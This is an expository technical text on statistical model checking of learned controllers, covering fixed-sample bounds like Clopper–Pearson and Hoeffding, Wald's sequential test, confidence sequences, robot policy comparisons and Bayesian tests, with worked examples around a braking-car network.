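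The car also enters an intersection differently after a straight road than it does in a test that begins at the intersection. To correct for this, the method weights each intersection run by how likely its starting state is at the end of the straight road, relative to how likely it was in the intersection test. It estimates both distributions by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed state and adds the curves. The method averages the scenarios' results when the program chooses between them at random, and averages over the possible orders when the program shuffles them. It assumes that the controller reacts only to the current state and that the two distributions overlap.

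Pomalapally and colleagues tested the built-in driving policy of MetaDrive on seven routes under four rules, for a total of 28 scenario–specification pairs. The routes combined straight roads, intersections, roundabouts and curves. For each route they compared direct simulation with the composed estimate, first with 1,000 runs per route or per piece of road, then with 15 minutes of simulation.

In 15 minutes the compositional method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation, because its runs are shorter and it simulates the pieces in parallel. The reference for each method was its own estimate from the experiment with 1,000 runs. Estimates deviated from this reference by 0.029 on average for the compositional method and 0.039 for direct simulation. The comparison therefore shows how quickly each method's estimates converge, and a method that converged quickly to a wrong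 value would also do well.

Comparing the two sets of 1,000-run estimates is more informative about accuracy. Across the 28 pairs, they differ by 0.039 on average. If both methods were unbiased and as precise as 1,000 direct runs, chance would produce an average difference of less than 0.02, so the composed estimates probably have some systematic error. The largest difference, 0.116, is for a rule about sustained steering on a route with three shuffled pieces, where direct simulation gave 0.310 and the composed method gave 0.426. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this difference to poor overlap between the states in which one piece ends and those in which the next begins.

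The speed advantage is also uncertain for the routes with choices and shuffles, which account for most of it. Direct simulation completed only 20 runs of the shuffled route in 15 minutes and 76 in an hour. For a rule about speeding up and slowing down, the estimate from those 76 runs differed by 0.188 from the 1,000-run value of 0.325. An estimate from 76 independent runs would fall within about 0.11 of that value 95% of the time, so the short and long experiments may not have sampled quite the same situations.

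When Pomalapally and colleagues gave both methods the same total amount of simulation for a single route, the methods performed almost equally, with mean deviations of 0.038 and 0.039. The benefit of composition therefore comes from running the pieces in parallel and re-using them. A developer checking one route gains little beyond a shorter wait, but composition could save a great deal of simulation across fifty routes built from the same four pieces.

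The composed estimate has no confidence bound. Pomalapally and colleagues mention a standard formula for choosing the number of runs, but it applies to direct simulation. A bound for the composed estimate would have to include the error in the kernel density estimates. That error vanishes only as the number of runs grows without limit, and it can build up from one piece of road to the next. The method is therefore useful for quick feedback during development, but a manufacturer who needs a sound bound for a particular route still has to simulate that route directly.

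A plain choice between scenarios is easier to handle than a sequence, because no scenario has to begin where another ended. The engineer can compute a lower bound for each scenario at a suitably higher confidence level, then average the bounds, weighting each by the probability of choosing that scenario. For sequences, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson et al., 2025) bounds the probability of error even when the order of the scenarios is unknown in advance. It calculates the bound on a simplified probabilistic model of the system, so the bound holds for the real network only if that model describes the network's errors correctly.

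## Estimating the probability from a fixed number of runs

In the simplest test plan for the braking car, the engineer chooses the number of runs, n, in advance, completes all n regardless of the results, and estimates p by the share of runs that pass, p̂. (Plans that stop as soon as there is enough evidence need different mathematics.) The choice of n depends on how close p̂ has to be to p and on how the engineer calculates a bound from the number of passes.

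### A number of runs that works for any component

Suppose p̂ has to lie within ε of p with confidence 1 − α. The usual formula for n starts from the chance that p̂ is too high by ε or more. A positive quantity with average m reaches a value c or more with probability at most m/c. Applied to exp(s·n(p̂ − p)), where s is any positive number, this means that the chance is at most the average of that quantity divided by exp(snε). Since the runs are independent, the average is a product of n factors, one for each run, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8) because a run scores either 0 or 1. Therefore

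P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(n(s²/8 − sε)).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). This is no greater than α if

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

Okamoto proved the inequality for pass-or-fail trials in 1959, in *Some inequalities relating to the partial sum of binomial probabilities*. In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding extended it to any independent quantities with known limits, which is the form given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*. The derivation uses Chernoff's technique, so the formula for n is named after him as well as Okamoto and Hoeffding.

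For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 runs. For ε = 0.001 it gives about 1.84 million, because dividing ε by ten multiplies n by a hundred.

The formula does not depend on p or the size of the network, because the bound exp(s²/8) holds for every p and the derivation uses nothing else about the component.

The formula is wasteful for the same reason. It has to allow for p = 1/2, where results vary most. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 1/2 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. With 18,445 runs and a p of 0.99, the standard error of p̂ is about 0.0007. An error of 0.01 would be nearly 14 standard errors, so its probability is far smaller than the 5% the engineer was prepared to accept.

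A half-width of 0.01 is also too large for θ = 0.99. If p̂ were 0.995, p could be anywhere from 0.985 to 1, and the manufacturer still could not accept the network.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a better method in 1934. It uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts instead of a limit that holds for all of them. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe it as turning the question round: given k passes in n runs, which values of p would make so many passes unlikely? For a lower bound, the engineer finds the value p_L at which k or more passes have a probability of exactly α:

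Σ C(n, i) · p_L^i · (1 − p_L)^(n − i) = α, summed from i = k to n.

If p were below p_L, the engineer would see k or more passes with probability less than α. The bound p_L is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which statistical software can compute directly.

If every run passes, the sum has only one term, p_L^n, so p_L is the n-th root of α. This reaches θ when

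n ≥ ln α / ln θ.

At 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires 299 runs for θ = 0.99 and 2,995 for θ = 0.999. The required number at this confidence level is approximately 3/(1 − θ).

The bound is sound for every p, meaning that it exceeds the true p with probability less than α. It exceeds p only when the number of passes is at least k, where k is the smallest count for which the probability of k or more passes is below α.

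Statisticians often call the method "exact", which Meggendorfer and colleagues consider slightly misleading because, for many values of p, its results are correct more often than the stated level. With 300 runs, for instance, the highest possible 95% lower bound is 0.990, so if the true p is 0.995, the bound is correct in every repetition rather than in 95% of them.

Many tools report a two-sided interval, which splits α between its two ends. After 299 passes, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.988, so an engineer who compared it with θ = 0.99 would reject the network needlessly. The lower end of a two-sided 90% interval is the 95% lower bound that the engineer needs.

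### Two failures in 1,000 runs

Suppose the engineer simulates 1,000 runs of the braking car and two of them fail. The estimate p̂ is 0.998. The 95% lower bound depends heavily on the method:

| Method | 95% lower bound on p | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.9957 | no |
| Wilson | 0.9940 | no |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.9937 | yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.9593 | yes |

The manufacturer can accept the network at θ = 0.99, with some margin, using the Clopper–Pearson bound. The same runs are not enough even for θ = 0.96 under Hoeffding's bound. The engineer would need about 23,400 runs, with the same share of failures, to reach 0.99 with Hoeffding.

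The Wald bound is the highest of the four, but it exceeds the true p too often. If the true p were 0.995, a Wald bound from 1,000 runs would be too high whenever two or fewer runs failed, which happens about 12% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson bound would be too high only if at most one run failed, which happens about 4% of the time.

### How many runs to plan

The table gives the number of runs needed to show that p is at least θ. All columns use Clopper–Pearson except the last, which uses Hoeffding's inequality and assumes no failures.

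| θ | 90%, no failures | 95%, no failures | 99%, no failures | 99.9%, no failures | 95%, up to two failures | 95%, no failures, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 29 | 44 | 66 | 61 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 59 | 90 | 135 | 124 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 | 628 | 14,979 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 6,294 | 1,497,867 |
| 0.9999 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 | 62,956 | 149,786,614 |

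Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% cuts the permitted chance of error by a factor of fifty but only multiplies the number of runs by 2.3. A stricter θ increases the number of runs much more, since allowing a tenth as many failures takes ten times as many.

The zero-failure plan needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects components that meet the requirement. A network with p = 0.995 exceeds the required 0.99 but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even a network with p = 0.999 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those runs. If the engineer plans 628 runs and allows up to two failures, the network with p = 0.999 passes 97% of the time, but the one with p = 0.995 still passes only 39% of the time.

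The engineer has to choose the plan before seeing any results. Suppose the engineer plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and then continues to 473 runs, the number required when one failure is allowed. Each plan on its own wrongly accepts a network with p just below 0.99 at most 5% of the time, but switching to the second plan after a failure raises that chance to about 7.6%.

### Why common intervals are unsound

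A sound interval reaches its stated confidence for every p, not just on average. Budde and colleagues list the well-known Wald, Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals as unsound. All five rely on the central limit theorem, by which the distribution of p̂ approaches a bell curve as n grows. When p is near 1 and n is moderate, the curve fits badly because most sets of runs contain few failures or none.

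In one of their examples, they used 500 runs to estimate an average that depended entirely on an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They used a normal interval, which is the Wald interval applied to averages. The 95% interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time, which is the chance that 500 runs include the event at all. If they don't, the interval has zero width and misses the true value. An engineer who tested a network with a p of 0.999 in this way would report perfect reliability in 61% of campaigns.

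Most practical cases are less extreme. Budde and colleagues also tested 44 benchmark problems, again estimating averages. They computed a 95% normal interval 5,000 times for each problem, from 1,000 runs each time. The intervals were correct 94.6% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst problem. The shortfall from 95% was statistically significant in ten problems.

A continuity correction widens the Wilson interval slightly to allow for counts being whole numbers. In 2024 Meggendorfer and colleagues listed the corrected interval among those that always reach the stated confidence. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of those researchers, later reported that it falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Contracts for safety-related components usually require both high confidence and a p close to 0 or 1.

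### What the tools do by default

Budde and colleagues also looked up the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers. A user can either set the number of runs and get an interval, or set the interval's half-width and let the tool determine the number of runs.

| Tool | User sets the number of runs | User sets the half-width |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | – |
| COSMOS | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Chow–Robbins |
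| FIG | Wilson | repeated Student's t |
| HYPEG | – | repeated Student's t |
| modes 3.1.265 | Okamoto (sound) | Chen |
| MultiVeStA | – | Chow–Robbins |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | repeated Student's t |
| SBIP | normal | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | – | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | repeated Clopper–Pearson |

The Student's t interval is closely related to the Wald interval. The Chow–Robbins method recomputes a Wald interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough, and the "repeated" methods do the same with other intervals. Stopping this way is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the results determine when sampling stops. Numerical checks support Chen's method, but it lacks a complete proof.

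Of the eight tools that accept a number of runs, five use a sound method, and three of those five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. Of the ten that accept a half-width, only two use a sound method, and both use Okamoto. The table lists defaults as of 2024, and Budde and colleagues took some of them from the tools' published descriptions without testing the software. An engineer should therefore check which method the installed version uses, and can avoid relying on that method by taking only the counts of runs and passes from the tool and computing the bound separately.

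Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson in both settings and advise against using the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities. They made Clopper–Pearson the default in version 3.1.281 of their tool, modes. Some other sound methods give shorter intervals but are complicated to program and slow to compute.

When the user sets the half-width ε, the tool can calculate the number of runs n in advance by assuming a pass rate of one half, which requires the most runs. For ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 from Okamoto's bound.

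If p is near 1, a two-step plan saves much more. The engineer uses part of the permitted chance of error on a small pilot test, which gives a rough interval for p, and then calculates n from the least favourable value in that interval. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a pilot of 1,000 runs produces ten failures. With 99% confidence, p is at least about 0.979. At that value, a second test at 96% confidence needs roughly 90,000 new runs, compared with about 960,000 if the engineer had planned for a p of one half. The two chances of error, 1% and 4%, add up to the permitted 5%.

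Clopper–Pearson applies only to pass-or-fail results. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for a score that can take any value between known limits, such as the share of good frames in a run. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses a related inequality to bound the whole distribution of scores.

### The cost of each run

If one machine simulates the braking car in real time, with 50-second runs one after another, 299 runs take about four hours and 2,995 take 42 hours. The 18,445 runs that Okamoto's bound requires for ε = 0.01 take almost 11 days, and the 1.84 million for ε = 0.001 take nearly three years.

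Runs take much longer if the simulation has to wait for a large model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the Schelling model of segregation, in which simulated residents of a grid move away if too few of their neighbours resemble them. In one version, a single resident relied on a language model to decide from descriptions which of its neighbours were similar, while all the other residents followed the ordinary rule.

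Twenty runs of the ordinary simulation took about 2 seconds in total. With the language model they took 8,917 seconds, or about seven and a half minutes per run, because every run included 61 calls to the model at roughly 7.3 seconds each. At that speed, 299 runs would take 37 hours and 2,995 would take more than 15 days. The 18,445 runs required by the Okamoto formula would take 95 days, compared with about half an hour for the ordinary simulation.

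Blando and colleagues needed only 20 runs because they were estimating the average share of satisfied residents, which hardly varied between runs, and accepted an interval 0.1 wide. Twenty runs would be far too few to test a pass-or-fail contract. The 95% confidence of their intervals is also in doubt, because they used MultiVeStA, whose default stopping rule is unsound. Fixing the number of runs in advance by Hoeffding's inequality would have required 738 runs for the same width, or almost four days of computing.

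They saved time by first testing four sizes of language model on the classification task alone, where each test took a few seconds. The two smallest models made mistakes or got stuck, so they were left out of the full simulation. Open-loop tests of the camera network can avoid some closed-loop runs in the same way. Independent simulations can also run in parallel on separate machines. A hundred machines would finish the 299 runs with the language model in about 22 minutes, although the total computing time would still be 37 hours.

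## Sequential tests that stop when the evidence suffices

A fixed plan requires the engineer to finish every run, even if the answer is obvious early. If 30 of the first 100 runs of the braking car fail, the engineer can reject the network at θ = 0.99 without the rest. In a sequential test, the engineer checks the results after each run and stops once they favour one verdict strongly enough. Abraham Wald published the best-known sequential test, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945, and Younes and Simmons used it in their 2002 method.

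### The likelihood ratio and its two limits

Wald's test compares two exact values of p. For θ = 0.99, the engineer might choose 0.995, where the test should accept the network, and 0.985, where it should reject it. These values are the edges of the indifference region. After each run the engineer updates the ratio

R = P(results so far, if p = 0.985) / P(results so far, if p = 0.995),

which starts at 1. A pass multiplies R by 0.985/0.995, which lowers it by about 1%. A failure multiplies it by 0.015/0.005 = 3.

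The engineer also sets two error rates, the chance of rejecting a network with p = 0.995 and the chance of accepting one with p = 0.985. If both are 5%, Wald's rule is to accept the network when R falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19 and to reject it when R rises to 0.95/0.05 = 19.

If no run fails, R falls to 1/19 after 292 runs. Each failure triples R, and it takes about 109 passes to undo that, because ln 3 divided by ln(0.995/0.985) is 108.8. With one failure, the test therefore accepts at run 402. The test can reject much sooner, since three failures within the first 37 runs are enough.

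If p is 0.995, Wald's formula gives an average length of 581 runs, because the logarithm of R falls by an average of 0.00456 per run and its average final value is 0.05 × 2.944 − 0.95 × 2.944 = −2.65. The formula assumes that R stops exactly on a limit, but a failure usually takes it past 19, and allowing for this raises the average to about 600 runs. A fixed-size test with the same two error rates needs 1,044 runs and accepts the network if at most nine fail. With 50-second runs on one machine, the sequential test saves about six hours on average.

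The length of any single test is hard to predict. About 23% of tests at p = 0.995 end at run 292, while some continue past run 1,044, because Wald's rule sets no maximum number of runs.

Wald's limits are also slightly approximate. They guarantee only that the chance of a false acceptance is at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, and in this example it is just over 5%. An engineer who needs a guarantee of at most 5% can accept at R = 1/20 instead, which takes 297 failure-free runs.

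Running simulations in parallel can bias a sequential test. If the monitor ends a run as soon as the contract fails, failing runs finish first, and a test that counts results as they arrive includes too many failures early on. Counting runs in the order they started avoids this.

### What the indifference region commits the engineer to

If p is 0.99, in the middle of the region, the test accepts about 40% of the time. Tests also take longest inside the region, averaging about 880 runs when p is 0.991, because the effects of passes and failures on R then nearly cancel out.

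An acceptance supports only the claim that p is above 0.985, because the 5% limit on false acceptance applies at p = 0.985 and below. That claim allows one and a half times as many failures as the requirement does. The manufacturer might easily misread the acceptance as 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound provided that the half-width of the region counts as the error ε of the result.

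A manufacturer who must show that p is at least 0.99 should put the lower edge at 0.99. The upper edge then determines how good a network must be to pass reliably. The table shows the consequences of several choices with both error rates at 5%. The averages come from Wald's formula and are a few per cent too low.

| Lower edge | Upper edge | Failure-free runs to accept | Extra passes per failure | Average runs if p is at the upper edge |
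|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.995 | 292 | 109 | 581 |
| 0.9875 | 0.9925 | 583 | 101 | 2,243 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 585 | 138 | 1,713 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 326 | 254 | 393 |

Halving the width of the region from 0.01 to 0.005 makes the test almost four times as long. *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (Zuliani, 2014) gives the general rule that the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the width. The test in the last row is attractive if the engineer expects a very good network, because it needs roughly 400 runs on average, while the fixed plan that allows two failures needs 628 for similar error rates. But a network with p = 0.995, which also meets the requirement, falls inside that test's region and is not assured of passing.

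Choosing the width of the indifference region before seeing any results is awkward. Zuliani describes a method by Koh and others that avoids this by starting with the widest possible region and adjusting it until the test can reach a decision. If time runs out first, the method reports p-values for both hypotheses and lets the user decide.

### SOCRATES and the early use on neural networks

Pham, Li and Sun (2020) applied Wald's test to neural networks in *SOCRATES*, an open-source platform for analysing them. They believed its engine was the only one that did statistical model checking on neural networks at the time. The engine draws random inputs, discards those that violate the assumption, and checks the guarantee on the rest, so its verdict concerns P(G | A). The default settings were a region of 0.005 on either side of θ and error rates of 5%, the same as in the braking example.

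One test checked a small network from ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. With θ at 0.95, the engine accepted the property after 300 samples. Under the test's formula, it stops at exactly 300 if one of the samples has violated the property. The platform's falsification engine then found a counterexample in less than a second. This is compatible with the first result because a θ below 1 allows some violations.

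The same pattern appeared across 2,494 combinations of a network and a property. At θ = 0.99 the statistical engine accepted 2,280 of them, although the falsifier had found counterexamples for about 1,000, so more than 700 accepted combinations had a known violation. Most of the tests checked whether small random changes to an input could change the network's answer. Random changes rarely hit the few pixels that matter, whereas an optimiser or an attacker searches for them, so the acceptances are little evidence that a network resists deliberate attacks.

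Pham and colleagues say that raising θ from 0.90 to 0.99 changes the level of statistical confidence, but the error rates stay at 5%.

### Why an ordinary interval does not survive repeated looks

An engineer might try to get the benefits of a sequential test by computing a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound after every run and stopping when it reaches 0.99. This has the same flaw as extending a 299-run plan to 473 runs after a failure, and each further extension makes it worse. The bound next reaches 0.99 at run 628 after two failures and at run 773 after three. If p is just below 0.99, so that any acceptance is wrong, the chance of a wrong acceptance by each point is:

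| Runs so far | Chance that the bound has reached 0.99 at least once |
|---|---|
| 299 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 10.7% |

The chance keeps growing because each further look gives another opportunity for a lucky streak. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for the usual kinds of interval there are true probabilities and error levels at which some interval in an endless series is certain to be wrong. An ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed pass rate strays from p by slightly more than that infinitely often. Kueffner and colleagues found the mistake in the correctness proofs of most earlier work on learning a system's transition probabilities from samples while also choosing its actions.

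For the same reason, an engineer who stops Wald's test early cannot put the final counts into the Clopper–Pearson formula and report the result as an ordinary 95% bound.

If a few looks are enough, the engineer can divide the permitted error among them. Four planned looks at 1.25% error each give 95% confidence overall, but the first acceptance then takes 437 failure-free runs instead of 299. For an unlimited series of looks, the permitted errors must add up to no more than 5%. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the looks are evenly spaced and the permitted error halves each time, the width of the confidence intervals never approaches zero, however many runs the engineer adds. Budde and colleagues describe Frey's method, which computes one stricter confidence level to use at every look, but the computation becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 runs.

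### Confidence sequences and e-values

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each run, that are *all* correct with probability at least 1 − α. The engineer can therefore check the interval after every run, stop for any reason, and resume later if the interval is too wide.

One construction treats each candidate value q for the true p as the odds offered in a game. Before run i, the engineer forecasts a pass with probability fᵢ, using only earlier results. If the run passes, the engineer's capital is multiplied by fᵢ/q, and if it fails, by (1 − fᵢ)/(1 − q). If q is the true probability, the average multiplier is

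q × fᵢ/q + (1 − q) × (1 − fᵢ)/(1 − q) = 1,

so no forecasting method can make money on average. Let Mₙ(q) be the capital after n runs, starting from 1. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever getting rich when q is true:

P(Mₙ(p) ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

At 95% confidence, the engineer rules out each q at which the capital has reached 20. The remaining values form the confidence sequence. Mₙ(q) is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The inverse of Wald's ratio, 1/R, is also an e-value, against the hypothesis that p is 0.985, so accepting at R = 1/20 is strictly sound.

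The price in runs depends on the forecasts. If every run passes, ruling out all values below 0.99 takes:

- 299 runs if the engineer always forecasts a pass with certainty, as in the fixed plan, but the first failure then reduces the capital to zero for good
- 332 runs if the forecast is always 0.999
- 449 runs if the engineer spreads the starting capital evenly over constant forecasts between 0.99 and 1
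- 984 runs if the engineer spreads it evenly over all forecasts between 0 and 1.

Cautious strategies need more runs when all goes well but recover better from failures. The engineer must choose a strategy before the first run. In long campaigns the relative increase in runs is small, because the best confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, the number of runs.

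Kueffner and colleagues report that their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. Part of this reduction came from using the samples better in a model with many unknown probabilities, so we shouldn't expect a similar saving when estimating a single probability p.

The engineer can choose when to stop the test but cannot change the component while it runs. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a betting confidence sequence to test a learned control policy. Its proof holds for any stopping rule, provided that the policy stays fixed during the test and never trains on the test runs.

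### Comparing robot policies with early stopping

Early stopping helps most when each trial takes a person's time. Laboratories often test a robot policy, the learned program that turns camera images into movements, in only 10 to 60 physical trials, because somebody has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for deciding which of two policies succeeds more often.

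The evaluator sets an error limit, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials. STEP divides the error limit evenly over the possible stopping points. For each point, an optimisation program finds as many combinations of successes as possible at which the evaluator can stop without exceeding the error allowed up to then. These calculations are done before the first trial, so during testing the evaluator only has to look up the current counts.

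Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with an older sequential method by Lai, with an anytime-valid test based on e-values, and with an "oracle", which is Wald's test given both policies' observed success rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that Wald's test needs the fewest trials on average for two exactly specified hypotheses, so the oracle shows roughly how much the other methods could still improve. The table gives the number of trials per policy before each method decided.

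| Task | Success rates | Trials available | STEP | Anytime-valid | Lai | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (real robot) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Spoon on towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 | 33 | 36 | 26 |
| Aubergine in basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 | 192 | 125 | 128 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 | 329 | 417 | 135 |

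When the policies differ a lot, all the methods stop early and the choice between them hardly matters. On the harder tasks, the anytime-valid test needed almost 50% more trials than STEP. It needs more because its guarantee holds for any number of trials, which is of little use to a laboratory that will never run more than 500. But each figure comes from one sequence of results, so a difference of a few trials isn't meaningful.

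In a separate simulation of 45 pairs of success rates, Snyder and colleagues re-ran Barnard's test, a standard comparison designed for a fixed number of trials, after every trial. Its false-positive rate exceeded the 5% limit, while the sequential methods stayed within it.

Sequential testing did not help with close comparisons on real hardware. Two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and no method reached a decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of this size requires a budget of about 500 trials. The towel-folding result applies only to the five starting arrangements tested, each repeated ten times. Using 50 different arrangements might have given another answer.

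A second test, N-SCORE, uses partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, score each trial between 0 and 1, for example by the share of the task that the robot completed. An evidence total starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the total has only a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop there and declare it better. On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests of success or failure. These are the largest savings, and typical ones may be smaller.

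Part of that gain comes from comparing average scores instead of success rates. A policy that always completes half of the task has an average score of 0.5 but never succeeds. One that completes the whole task in 40% of trials and does nothing in the others scores 0.4. N-SCORE would eventually rank the first policy higher, although the second is better under a contract that requires the finished task. Neither STEP nor N-SCORE tests a policy against a required probability, so the better of two policies may still fall short of θ. An engineer who has used either method to choose between two braking networks still needs to test the chosen one against the required 0.99, using fresh runs.

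## Bayesian tests and estimates

The methods described so far treat p as a fixed, unknown number, and their confidence levels describe the procedure. They do not let the engineer say that *this* network has a 95% probability of meeting its requirement, which is what most people would like to know. Bayesian statistics allows such statements because it expresses the engineer's uncertainty about p as a probability distribution, which every run updates. The engineer has to supply an initial distribution, called the prior, before the first run, and most of the controversy is about where that prior comes from.

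### How runs update the distribution

The usual prior is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

The Beta(a, b) prior is uniform when a = b = 1, so every value of p is equally likely. If k of n runs pass, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the probability of those results, p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The product has the same form as the prior, so the posterior distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Each pass adds 1 to the first parameter and each failure adds 1 to the second.

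If the engineer starts from the uniform prior and all n runs of the braking car pass, the posterior probability that p is below 0.99 is 0.99^(n + 1), which first drops below 5% at n = 298. The zero-failure rule requires 299 runs. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is a quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), while the uniform prior leads to the posterior Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), so the prior has the same effect on the lower bound as one extra pass. For 1,000 runs with two failures, both methods give a 95% lower bound of 0.9937.

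Other priors can change the count considerably:

| Prior | Failure-free runs for a 95% posterior probability that p ≥ 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Uniform, plus 17 passes and one failure by an earlier version: Beta(18, 2) | 454 |
| Uniform: Beta(1, 1) | 298 |
| Jeffreys prior, a common default: Beta(½, ½) | 191 |
| Uniform, plus 200 passes by an earlier version: Beta(201, 1) | 98 |
| Half the probability above 0.99 and half below, uniform within each part | 17 |

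Neither the prior in the last row nor the uniform prior is neutral. The prior in the last row gives the network an equal chance of meeting the requirement or not, but it does so by putting half of the probability in the narrow range from 0.99 to 1. It spreads the other half over everything from 0 to 0.99, mostly over networks so bad that a few runs would expose them, but a network with p = 0.9 would pass all 17 runs about one time in six. The uniform prior gives the network only a 1% chance of meeting the requirement before the first run.

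### Two rules for stopping

Jha, Clarke and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems*, introduced the first Bayesian hypothesis test for statistical model checking in 2009. After every run, their algorithm computes the Bayes factor

B = P(results | p ≥ θ) / P(results | p < θ),

where each probability is an average over the corresponding part of the prior. The algorithm accepts the component when B exceeds a chosen limit T, rejects it when B falls below 1/T, and otherwise simulates another run. B is also the factor by which the results have changed the odds that the component meets its requirement.

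The Bayesian test doesn't need an indifference region, because it compares all values of p above θ with all values below it. Zuliani notes that Wald's test is the special case in which the prior allows only two values of p and gives them equal probability. The number of runs grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between p and θ. In Wald's test, it depends in much the same way on the width of the indifference region.

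*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) describes a second procedure for estimating p. The user chooses a half-width, such as 0.01, and a probability, such as 99%. After each run, the algorithm places an interval of that half-width around the posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), and shifts it if it would extend beyond 0 or 1. The algorithm stops once the posterior probability inside the interval exceeds the chosen probability.

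### The fuel-control study

Zuliani and colleagues tried both procedures on a model of a petrol engine's fuel controller, built in the simulation software Simulink. Three sensors fail at random and recover after one second. The controller can compensate for one failed sensor, but it shuts the engine down if two or more fail together. The property is that the fuel flow never stays at zero for a full second during the first 100 seconds.

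The table shows the results for four settings of the fault rates, with uniform priors. The tests used T = 1,000, and the estimates used a half-width of 0.01 with 99% probability.

| Mean seconds between faults, by sensor | Estimate of p | Runs to estimate p | Test at θ = 0.9 | Test at θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.356 | 15,205 | rejected after 8 | rejected after 2 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.853 | 8,331 | rejected after 710 | rejected after 8 |
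| 20, 10, 20 | 0.984 | 1,121 | accepted after 44 | rejected after 1,626 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.996 | 227 | accepted after 44 | accepted after 239 |

The longest test, with 1,626 runs, took a little over an hour on a desktop computer, and almost all of that time was simulation. Zuliani and colleagues compare their estimates with a Hoeffding-type bound, which requires 23,026 runs whatever the value of p. The estimate in the last row takes about a hundred times fewer runs, but little of that reduction comes from the prior. It takes 227 runs when none of them fail, and the zero-failure rule needs 228 to show with 99% confidence that p is at least 0.98.

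Repeating the tests with priors concentrated around the true probability reduced the 239 runs to 201, the 1,626 to 1,463, and the 710 to 255. However, Zuliani and colleagues had obtained these priors by running their own estimation procedure on the same model. Counting those runs as well, the informed tests needed no fewer runs in total. The experiment therefore shows how much a good prior helps only when one is already available.

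### What the error limit covers

Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 1/T, whatever the prior, which is 0.1% for T = 1,000. But a component with p just below 0.99 passes 239 runs in a row about 9% of the time, and the test then wrongly accepts it. If the component fails once in those runs, the test can still accept it at run 400, which raises the total probability of wrong acceptance to about 13%. Later chances to accept it raise the total further.

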